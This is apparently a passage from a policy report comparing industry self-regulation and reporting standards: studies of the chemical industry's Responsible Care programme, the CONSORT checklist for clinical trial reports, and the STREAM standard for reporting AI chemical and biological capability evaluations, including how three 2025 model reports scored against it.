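A simple total of pounds released would count a pound of food colouring the same as a pound of phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its sector and year. A plant's score was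 the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of comparable non-members. This difference was small, about 6% of the standard deviation of firms' scores (0.8), but statistically significant. For individual plants, the difference was 0.021 points a year.

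The comparison could still mislead if members differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis with fixed effects, which compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so this analysis had few cases to compare. King and Lenox conclude that the data give no evidence of a benefit, and they are more cautious about claiming harm.

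The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. One possible explanation is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it, which may have led those companies to cut emissions faster. Another is that members had reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

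### Correcting for who joins

Companies choose whether to join, and this can bias a comparison of members with non-members in either direction. The programme will look worse than it is if companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, and better than it is if companies that were going to cut pollution anyway join to get credit.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which make a firm more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure at a plant in New Jersey makes it worthwhile for Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The study therefore used the characteristics of a firm's other plants as instruments. For a larger sample that included single-plant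 firms, it used other instruments, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of a plant's operations, rose by 15.1%.

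The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger analysed 2,735 plants and mostly found no significant difference in pollution intensity. Their 95% interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction would be small for a code with a whole section on preventing pollution.

The method also depends on assumptions that nobody can fully verify, although statistical tests can detect some violations. If Dow took a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, the New Jersey plant would affect Louisiana's pollution directly, and the instrument would be invalid. Firms that belonged to the association in the 1980s may also have differed from other firms in ways that affected their later emissions.

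Pollution was only one of the programme's concerns. The industry wrote the codes after an accident, and plant managers may have put process safety first. A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership did improve safety. An accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. This may be why the same weakly enforced programme had different results for accidents and emissions.

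### Third-party certification

In the mid-1990s the association began offering members an optional outside check. A consultant hired by the association assembled teams of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. According to Nash, a team would confirm that a company had a written plan for a transport accident but would not judge whether the plan worked.

A larger change came in 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so carrying out those activities did little to set a company apart. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that it had already replaced the codes with a modern management system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that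 credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

Certification became compulsory in 2005, unlike the audits of aid organisations. Accredited auditing firms had to visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew the certificate every three years. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting, assessing and meeting environmental goals, but did not hold it to any specific level of emissions.

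In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested whether certification affected plants' emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at plants outside the programme. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect.

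*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the 2013 draft of the study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, found no average difference between members' and non-members' rates of decline in emissions after certification began. A simple comparison could easily have suggested that certification worked, because the gap between the two groups' average emissions narrowed by about 58,000 pounds. But members started from a higher level, so equal percentage cuts would also have narrowed the gap. If one plant emits 200,000 pounds and another 100,000, and both cut 10%, the gap shrinks by 10,000 pounds. The study also found hints of an effect in 2009 and 2010. Certification may have taken several years to work, but those years also followed a financial crisis that could have affected the two groups differently.

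Certification did not clearly reduce accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no statistically significant average effect. This result concerns only what the audits added, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that membership improved safety.

### Did poor performers join for cover?

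In economics, adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the least desirable participants. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, heavy polluters gain the most from the shared label. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this among the main threats to industry codes.

Some of the evidence fits this. King and Lenox found that firms with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members in 1990. Membership also seems to have given firms some protection from regulators. Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones.

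However, most members did not join the trade association to take part in Responsible Care. In the data for Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, 89% of the records for participating plants came from firms that had already belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989. These firms were already paying for lobbying and other services when the association made the codes a condition of membership. Large, well-known firms were also more likely to be members, and they had an honest reason to take part, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox checked whether many dirty firms joined the programme after 1990 or many clean ones left, and found neither.

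Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in their draft that pollution intensity increased most at plants that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest plants improved, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. Adverse selection predicts the reverse, that the dirtiest members would exploit the programme most. It therefore explains part of why members were dirtier than non-members, but not why membership failed to make them cleaner.

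### Did it matter that nobody was expelled?

The second explanation is moral hazard. Once a company has the label, it can save money by doing less. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another, and a trade association depends on its members' dues. Nash reports that some companies did resign under pressure to improve, but they then no longer had to report their progress.

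The slow improvement of members and the rise in pollution that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found are both consistent with this account. No study can test it directly, because there was never a period with expulsions to compare with one without. The closest thing to a test is certification, which made shirking easier to detect but did not reduce emissions.

That result could mean that detection is useless without a penalty. It seems at least as likely that there was little to detect, because a company could meet every requirement and go on polluting as before. In that case, expelling companies that broke the codes would not have helped much. Outside audits of management systems don't always fail, though. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut emissions more than uncertified ones.

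### Industries with only a few firms

These studies needed hundreds of companies, with many on each side of the comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in a concentrated industry, almost every firm tends to adopt a code at the same time, leaving no firms to compare them with. Too few companies build the most capable AI models to allow this kind of analysis. If they all adopted a standard in the same year and their models then became safer, it would be hard to tell whether the standard was the cause.

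The results also don't show that a code would fail in such an industry. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. One scholar of the industry credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation had weakened the competition between them. It could also turn to a regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Because the two programs differed in all these ways, nobody can say how much of the institute's success came from the small number of firms and how much from the regulator.

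Having few members could help or hinder an industry association. A few firms can watch one another closely, and each suffers more of the damage when the industry loses public trust. But an association with six members would find it even harder to expel one than an association with 191. Studies of AI standards would need public data, as the chemical studies did. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims only because the law made every large plant report its emissions in the same units, whether or not its owner had joined.

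## The CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of the minimum that researchers should report about a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get a new treatment and which get a comparison, such as a placebo. Researchers publish trial reports, so anyone can compare a report with the checklist, and several teams have done this for thousands of trials. Reports have become more complete since the first version of the checklist came out in 1996, but many still leave out how the researchers assigned patients to treatments.

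CONSORT is the closest older model for standards on reporting AI tests. STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, cites it. Each item works as a yes/no indicator, such as whether authors tell readers where to find the trial's protocol (its written plan). CONSORT sets no pass mark. A diagram accounts for the patients at each stage of the trial, and a companion document explains every item and gives published examples, much as Sphere's guidance notes do.

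### How the drafters chose the items

A group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors wrote the first CONSORT checklist, and their successors revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues describe the latest revision in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025). They searched the literature for comments on the 2010 version, built a database of evidence on reporting and bias, and collected suggestions from the leaders of related guidelines. They then submitted the possible changes to a Delphi survey, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants, of whom 290 stayed to the third. Most were statisticians, epidemiologists or other specialists in methods, and only 17 were patient representatives.

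Thirty invited experts discussed the results online over two days in March 2023. They held anonymous polls on disputed items, but the polls were advisory and had no fixed threshold for agreement. A smaller executive group then agreed on the wording and sent the draft back to the experts for comment.

Consensus therefore decides what goes into CONSORT, as it does with the Sphere Handbook, but CONSORT's drafters publish their reasons and the relevant research for each item, which is close to what the London researchers asked Sphere to do. The evidence is strongest for allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment secret from whoever enrols patients. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which trials with inadequate or unclear concealment produced larger estimates of treatment effects than trials that reported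 adequate concealment. The findings are more mixed for blinding, which means keeping people unaware, after assignment, of who got which treatment.

The 2025 version has 30 items, up from 25. The drafters added seven items, revised three and dropped one. The dropped item, on how widely the findings apply, is now part of the item on limitations. Authors now have to state how others can get the data and statistical code, what conflicts of interest they have, how they looked for harms, how they handled missing data and what treatment patients actually received. A new section on open science groups the items on registration, protocols, data and funding. Authors must also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned.

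### Reporting how patients were assigned

A doctor who knows that the next patient to enrol will get the placebo may delay enrolling a very sick patient until the next place is for the new drug. The two groups will then differ before treatment starts. Three CONSORT items cover the safeguards against this. The passages below are invented, but those in the last column follow the published examples.

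| Authors must report | Does not meet the item | Meets the item |
|---|---|---|
| Who generated the random sequence, and how | "We randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo." | "A statistician with no other role in the trial generated the sequence with a computer." |
| How they applied the sequence and kept it secret | "We concealed the allocation." | "The pharmacy packed the tablets in identical, opaque containers, numbered in the order of the sequence." |
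| Whether the staff who enrolled and assigned patients could see the sequence | "Nurses enrolled the patients." | "The nurses who enrolled patients and handed out the containers had no access to the sequence." |

The word "random" is not enough because researchers sometimes use it for methods that aren't random, such as alternating between treatments or going by date of birth, which let anyone enrolling patients predict the assignments. "Double blind" is also vague. In a survey about 200 trials described that way, the researchers who ran them reported 18 different combinations of people who had been unaware of the treatment. CONSORT therefore has authors name the groups they blinded.

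### A complete report of a poor trial

Suppose researchers write that a computer generated the sequence, that they taped the list to the clinic wall, and that the doctor who enrolled patients could read it. They have reported how they generated the sequence, how they applied it and who could see it, but the trial is still unreliable, and a careful reader can tell this from the report.

CONSORT's drafters state that it is not an instrument for assessing quality and does not specify correct methods. An editor who ranked trials by their checklist scores might place a trial that fully reported a poor method above a well-run trial whose report failed to describe the containers used to conceal the allocation sequence. Hopewell and colleagues note that some trials with no mention of concealment in the published report had, according to their protocols, concealed the sequence properly.

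CONSORT sets standards for reporting rather than for methods because the right method depends on the trial, and some safeguards are impossible in some trials. For example, nobody can blind patients in a study that compares the pain of drawing blood from the ear and from the thumb. That study would fail a rule that every trial must blind its patients, but the researchers can still report that they did not blind them. CONSORT leaves the judgement to readers and tries to ensure that they have the facts they need.

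### Journals that endorse the checklist

More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence. The review included 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, and one of its main comparisons was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and those that did not. It used 27 measures of completeness: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four parts of the item on blinding, and an overall score.

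Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures. Only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level. One was the overall score, which was higher by 0.68 standard deviations. The table gives the other four.

| What authors reported adequately | Ratio of endorsing to other journals | 99% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they concealed assignments | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 | 2,396 |
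| How they set the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 | 1,843 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 | 513 |

A ratio of 1.81 means the share of trials with an adequate description was 81% higher in endorsing journals. That could be 18% of trials against 10%, or 90% against 50%, so readers cannot judge from the ratio alone how good the reports were. Turner and colleagues considered reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT still "sub-optimal".

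The evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The 2025 statement quotes the result of 25 out of 27 next to the total of 16,604 trials, but no measure in this comparison included more than 2,396 trials. Half of the measures were based on six evaluations or fewer, and many of the evaluations had low or unclear validity. The small difference in scientific background was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers excluded evaluations that did not fit their definition of endorsement.

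None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, so the journals that endorsed it may already have had stricter editors, just as the companies that joined Responsible Care differed from those that didn't. Four members of the review team also had an interest in the result, since three led CONSORT and one worked on its research staff. The review is reasonable evidence that reports are more complete in endorsing journals, but weak evidence that endorsement caused the difference.

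### Switched outcomes in five leading journals

An outcome is something a trial measures to compare the groups, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks. Researchers are supposed to name their outcomes in a protocol or a public registry before the trial starts. Otherwise they could measure many things and report only the ones that came out well. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show an apparent effect. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change.

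In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers. They compared each trial's published outcomes with those in its protocol, or with its registry entry if no pre-trial protocol was publicly available. They sent the journal a correction letter whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy.

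| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial.

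The editors' replies showed that a journal can endorse CONSORT without requiring authors to follow it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It added that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol themselves, a task that had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* both argued that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although articles in both journals had reported unplanned ones. *Annals* editors preferred protocols to registries, which they called outdated and vague, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol dating from before the trial began.

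*Annals* also objected that the discrepancies would not have changed how anyone interpreted the trials. This objection fairly limits what the 87% figure shows, because Goldacre and colleagues counted every undeclared change, large or small, without judging whether it misled readers. But their coding had only two known errors among 756 discrepancies, and waiving the rule for harmless changes would require editors to judge which changes are harmless.

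The *New England Journal* had the best record on main outcomes, even though it rejected the checklist. The *BMJ* had the worst, despite issuing the only formal correction of a trial's outcomes, but its three trials are too few to judge a journal by. Still, a reader could not have predicted these results from the list of endorsers.

### Newer measurements

*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score 21,041 open-access trial reports against the 2010 checklist. Articles from 1966 to 1990, before CONSORT existed, reported 27% of the items, and articles from 2010 to 2024 reported 57%. Over the whole period, only 16% of articles described how the researchers had applied and concealed the random sequence. Four reviewers checked the model's judgements on 70 articles and found 81%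 correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. The model read only the main article, so it counted details in a separate protocol as missing.

Adherence varies widely between specialties and between trials. *A Critical Appraisal of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* covered 131 trials of osteopathic treatment and also found average adherence of 57%, but individual trials ranged from 18% to 97%. Adherence is lower in abstracts. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* assessed 400 abstracts against a version of CONSORT for abstracts and found median adherence of 43%, and none of them adequately described the random assignment.

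Some of the variation comes from the scorer. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three language models the same 20 trials and instructions. ChatGPT-4o scored the trials at 81% on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 55%. No human scored them, so nobody knows which model was most accurate. The models agreed almost completely on whether authors had given the background and objectives, and disagreed most on whether they had explained why the trial ended.

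People have similar trouble. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two trained reviewers agreed fully on explicit items, such as who could join the trial, but only moderately on allocation concealment. GPT-4o-mini also often marked items as missing when they didn't apply, such as changes to methods in a trial that made none, and Srinivasan and colleagues had to drop four such items. A difference of ten points between two studies may therefore reflect only their scoring rules.

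### Endorsing, asking and checking

A journal can endorse CONSORT by adding a sentence to its instructions to authors, which takes almost no effort. It can also ask authors to submit a completed checklist showing where in the manuscript they report each item, or have someone compare the manuscript with the checklist before publication. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser whether it merely recommended CONSORT or required a completed checklist, and they had too little information to tell whether editors checked compliance. Their ratios therefore average over journals that made very different efforts.

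Authors complete the CONSORT checklist themselves, which makes them go through every item and helps an editor find the right passage, but they can tick an item that the text does not meet. Dozens of journals now require a completed checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018). Many others only recommend it. In *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis*, a study of trials in a rare group of blood vessel diseases, 15 of 20 journals told authors to follow CONSORT, and eight asked for the checklist or wanted it available on request. Only one trial was published with a checklist attached, though other authors may have sent theirs to the editor alone. The trials still met a median of 83% of the items, so a missing checklist is weak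 evidence of a bad report.

Researchers have used randomised trials to test ways of raising adherence. This avoids a problem with comparing journals that endorse CONSORT with those that don't, since the endorsing journals may already be stricter. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* tested an online aid for authors, and recruited only journals that endorsed CONSORT without requiring a completed checklist. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* sets out a trial in which reviewers look for the ten most important and poorly reported items. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a CONSORT expert evaluate 12 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* and compared them with 12 that went through the usual process. With only 24 manuscripts, the trial could detect only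 a large effect.

Someone with only the manuscript and the checklist can see that the authors left out how they concealed assignments. To discover that they dropped an outcome, the checker also needs the protocol or the registry entry. Goldacre and colleagues expect this comparison to take a journal less time than it took them, because an editor can ask the authors to explain an apparent discrepancy. They suggest that CONSORT divide its list of journals into those that "endorse" the checklist and those that "enforce" it, or accredit journals that can show compliance.

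Medical editors have already enforced one requirement, trial registration. In 2005 the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that they would not consider unregistered trials, and Goldacre and colleagues call this the key driver of registration. Many countries also require registration by law, so the journals' policy is not the only cause. Among the vasculitis trials, 94% were registered, while 10% mentioned following the CONSORT checklist.

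## The STREAM standard for reporting AI evaluations

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what AI developers should disclose about their tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Eight researchers published it in August 2025. Like CONSORT, it covers how fully someone reports a test, not how well they ran it. A medical journal can refuse a paper that ignores CONSORT, but AI developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can reject one that ignores STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that each left out much of what the checklist requires.

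### Who drafted it, and why it starts with chemistry and biology

Researchers from METR, SecureBio (which tests AI models for biological risks), the governance research group GovAI and Stanford University wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* together with an independent researcher. They cite two examples of companies making misleading safety claims. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years.

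The drafters started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for judging reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, based on gaps they had seen in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. The drafters then received comments from 23 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the drafters clarified the wording in response.

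This consultation was much smaller than CONSORT's. It also gave AI companies a say in a standard for judging their own reports. The drafters changed or removed criteria when the people they consulted said the required information was too sensitive to disclose.

STREAM starts with chemical and biological misuse because security agencies and police have long studied it, and because there seems to be more agreement on what level of AI capability would be dangerous there than in most other areas. The drafters had limited time, so version 1 covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It leaves out expert red teaming and human uplift studies, except for preliminary advice in an appendix that refers readers to CONSORT and other trial guidelines.

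This is a serious limit because benchmarks, though easier to standardise, may not be the evidence that matters most in a decision to release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that models are approaching the maximum score on many benchmarks and that uplift studies can give a closer estimate of the real risk.

### The six groups of criteria

The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What developers must report |
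|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and misuse scenario that the test concerns, the scores that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and the graders, their method and their level of agreement |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for bringing out its best performance |
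| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The scores, qualifications and working conditions of human experts, or a reason for having no human comparison and something to replace it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time available to consider the results, and any disagreements |

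All 28 criteria rarely apply to a single test. Three of the grading criteria apply only to human graders and three only to models that grade, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Another three apply if the developer describes a human comparison, or two if it explains why there is none. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to a typical test.

The threat relevance criteria require developers to explain how a score relates to a danger. STREAM gives an invented example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. Without this explanation, a reader would not know how to interpret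 a score of 55%.

The criteria on test construction and grading cover choices that can change a score even if the model stays the same. For example, multiple-choice questions can contain clues to the right answer. Developers often have a second model grade open-ended answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites research in which grading models favoured answers from their own model family. The developer must therefore name the grading model and report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts.

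Safeguards are one of the main topics of the elicitation criteria, because a model that refuses to answer can look harmless. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with other models on questions about dangerous human pathogens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If SecureBio had published only a score that counted refusals as wrong answers, readers would have seen a figure under 10% for Opus 4.

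STREAM's drafters expect the average and best scores to be the most informative measures of performance, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than typical behaviour. Developers must also report the uncertainty, but they may choose how to measure it. For example, SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on a 322-question virology test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. The choice of questions alone could add a standard error of up to 2.8 percentage points, so the ±0.3 almost certainly covers only the variation between runs. A report could satisfy STREAM with either kind of uncertainty, leaving readers to work out which one it gives.

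The baseline criteria cover the human experts in similar detail, including their time limit, resources and motivation. If experts rush through a test for no reward, their scores will be low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

Finally, developers must interpret the results as a whole. They must describe what evidence would have led to a different conclusion and how much the model might improve within three to six months as people find better ways to use it. They must also report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, because some teams have had only hours or days.

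### How the scoring works

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" part. A model report that contains everything in the minimum earns half a point. One that also contains all or most of the details for full credit earns a point, and anything less than the minimum earns nothing.

For instance, one criterion sets a minimum of "at least one example item and answer for each evaluation". For full credit, the developer must also state whether the example is representative of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat, and explain any limitation. The reports below are invented.

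| What the model report contains | Points |
|---|---|
| "This test measures skill in laboratory troubleshooting." | 0 |
| A question about why cell cultures keep dying two days after thawing, with a sample answer | 0.5 |
| The same question and answer, followed by: "About half of the questions are harder than this one, and most concern similar laboratory techniques." | 1 |

The developer in the second row may have picked the easiest question in the test, and the reader could not tell. The third developer could do the same and still earn the full point if it said so.

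STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report, so that outsiders can find all the evidence in one place. If the paper introducing a benchmark includes human experts' scores but the developer's report does not repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them.

Unlike CONSORT, which sets no pass mark, *STREAM (ChemBio)* counts a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. It awards half points to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith.

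### Full marks for a poor test

A developer can earn full marks for its report on a bad test, as researchers can with CONSORT. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that a report can comply even when the tests or the conclusions are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have enough information to discover the flaws. The drafters warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. Some criteria also give credit for disclosing an omission. For example, a developer that never checked its automated grader against human experts gets full credit if it says so and explains why.

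That is reasonable as long as somebody reads the explanation. An expert who learns that nobody checked the grader can give the result less weight, but a customer who sees only a high total score wouldn't know to do so.

Selective publication is harder to detect, because scorers assess only the tests that appear in the model report. A developer could run ten tests, publish the six most reassuring and score well on all six. Because the medical trials they checked had protocols or registry entries, Goldacre and colleagues could catch researchers who switched outcomes. STREAM gives credit for disclosing whether the developer registered in advance how it would interpret the results, but it does not require a public list of planned tests. Some of its requirements also apply only "where applicable", and the drafters concede that outsiders often cannot tell when a developer has ignored one.

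### One statement for a whole group of tests

A model report may cover half a dozen chemical and biological tests or more, and much of the information is the same for all of them. STREAM therefore lets developers state some things once for the whole group:

- The misuse scenarios of concern.
- The versions of the model and the safeguards on each.
- The standard elicitation methods.
- Everything in the results interpretation group.

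If a developer states at the start of the section that the model had no internet access and could use up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, it need not repeat this under each test. But if the developer allowed web search in one test, it must report the exception there. It must also label which version of the model took each test. Scorers assess the interpretation criteria once per model report rather than once per test, so a report with eight tests requires five of these judgements instead of 40.

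A general conclusion could hide one worrying result among seven reassuring ones. To earn full credit, the developer must therefore explain how much each test contributed to the conclusion.

This provision partly answers the objection that STREAM asks too much of safety teams, who often work to tight release schedules. In sample answers written for the standard, many criteria took only a few sentences. STREAM also provides a three-page template, with one part for the shared information and another to fill in for each test. When a company hires an outside evaluator, the evaluator can fill in the parts it knows best.

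*Evaluation Cards* is more sceptical about checklists. It argues that they are tiring to fill in and make different teams duplicate work, and that developers have rarely adopted them. It proposes assembling records automatically from public information instead, which saves effort but cannot recover anything a developer never disclosed.

Reporting facts that the testers already have, such as the number of questions, seems to add little burden. The forecasts are more burdensome because full credit requires a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold, and a company may not want its competitors to know that.

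### Disclosure and hazardous information

Some test questions contain dangerous information. STREAM lets developers black out the sensitive parts of an example as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The sample in STREAM hides the pathogen, the trait in question and the protocol steps, but gives the approximate length of some of the missing passages. A developer can also leave out a detail if it shares the detail with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the model report. Scorers then treat the detail as disclosed.

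The industry's Frontier Model Forum sets a different limit on what to publish. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts main findings, study limitations and results on public benchmarks in a tier for everyone. Fully specified threat models, in-depth evaluation methods and detailed analysis are shared only with trusted networks, while private datasets and specific vulnerabilities remain private. Some items can change tier depending on the test results.

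A developer that followed these tiers would withhold some of the information STREAM includes in its standard for public reports, especially elicitation methods, which must appear in "a high degree of detail" for full credit. The conflict over threat models may be smaller. STREAM's sample describes a small group of novices with a modest budget and the kind of help they would need, which explains the purpose of the test without giving an attacker a plan.

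Canada's innovation department (ISED) takes a middle position in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and the developer. For hazardous datasets, it suggests that evaluators explain how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps publish synthetic examples. Synthetic examples would protect the real questions but would probably earn no credit under STREAM, which requires an item from the test itself.

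Secrecy can also protect the test, because a later model trained on published questions may do well from having seen the answers. ISED therefore proposes that evaluators keep some questions private. It doesn't specify how many, but warns that the risk would fall substantially only if they withheld a large proportion. This is compatible with STREAM, since publishing one question out of several hundred reveals very little.

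Developers largely decide for themselves what is too dangerous to publish, and a company could use this to hide an embarrassing result. SecureBio's policy for its own reports is meant to prevent this. It withholds hazardous material based on a list of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, or after consulting academics, civil society and governments. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot have unfavourable findings removed. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. A similar rule in STREAM would help readers judge how much an omission matters.

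A third party's statement is also only as good as its access and independence, which a separate standard, AEF-1, covers.

### What three model reports left out

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, scored the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, so the scores measure how far developers' ordinary practice was from STREAM rather than their compliance with it.

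For most tests, two of the three assessors scored each criterion independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the scores and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Because of time constraints, only one person made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The team sent its judgements to each company's safety team for comment before finalising them.

The table gives the number of applicable criteria for which a report earned at least half a point.

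| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended questions | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory biology, its best result | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and a public test of weapons-related knowledge, its joint best results | 5 of 19 |

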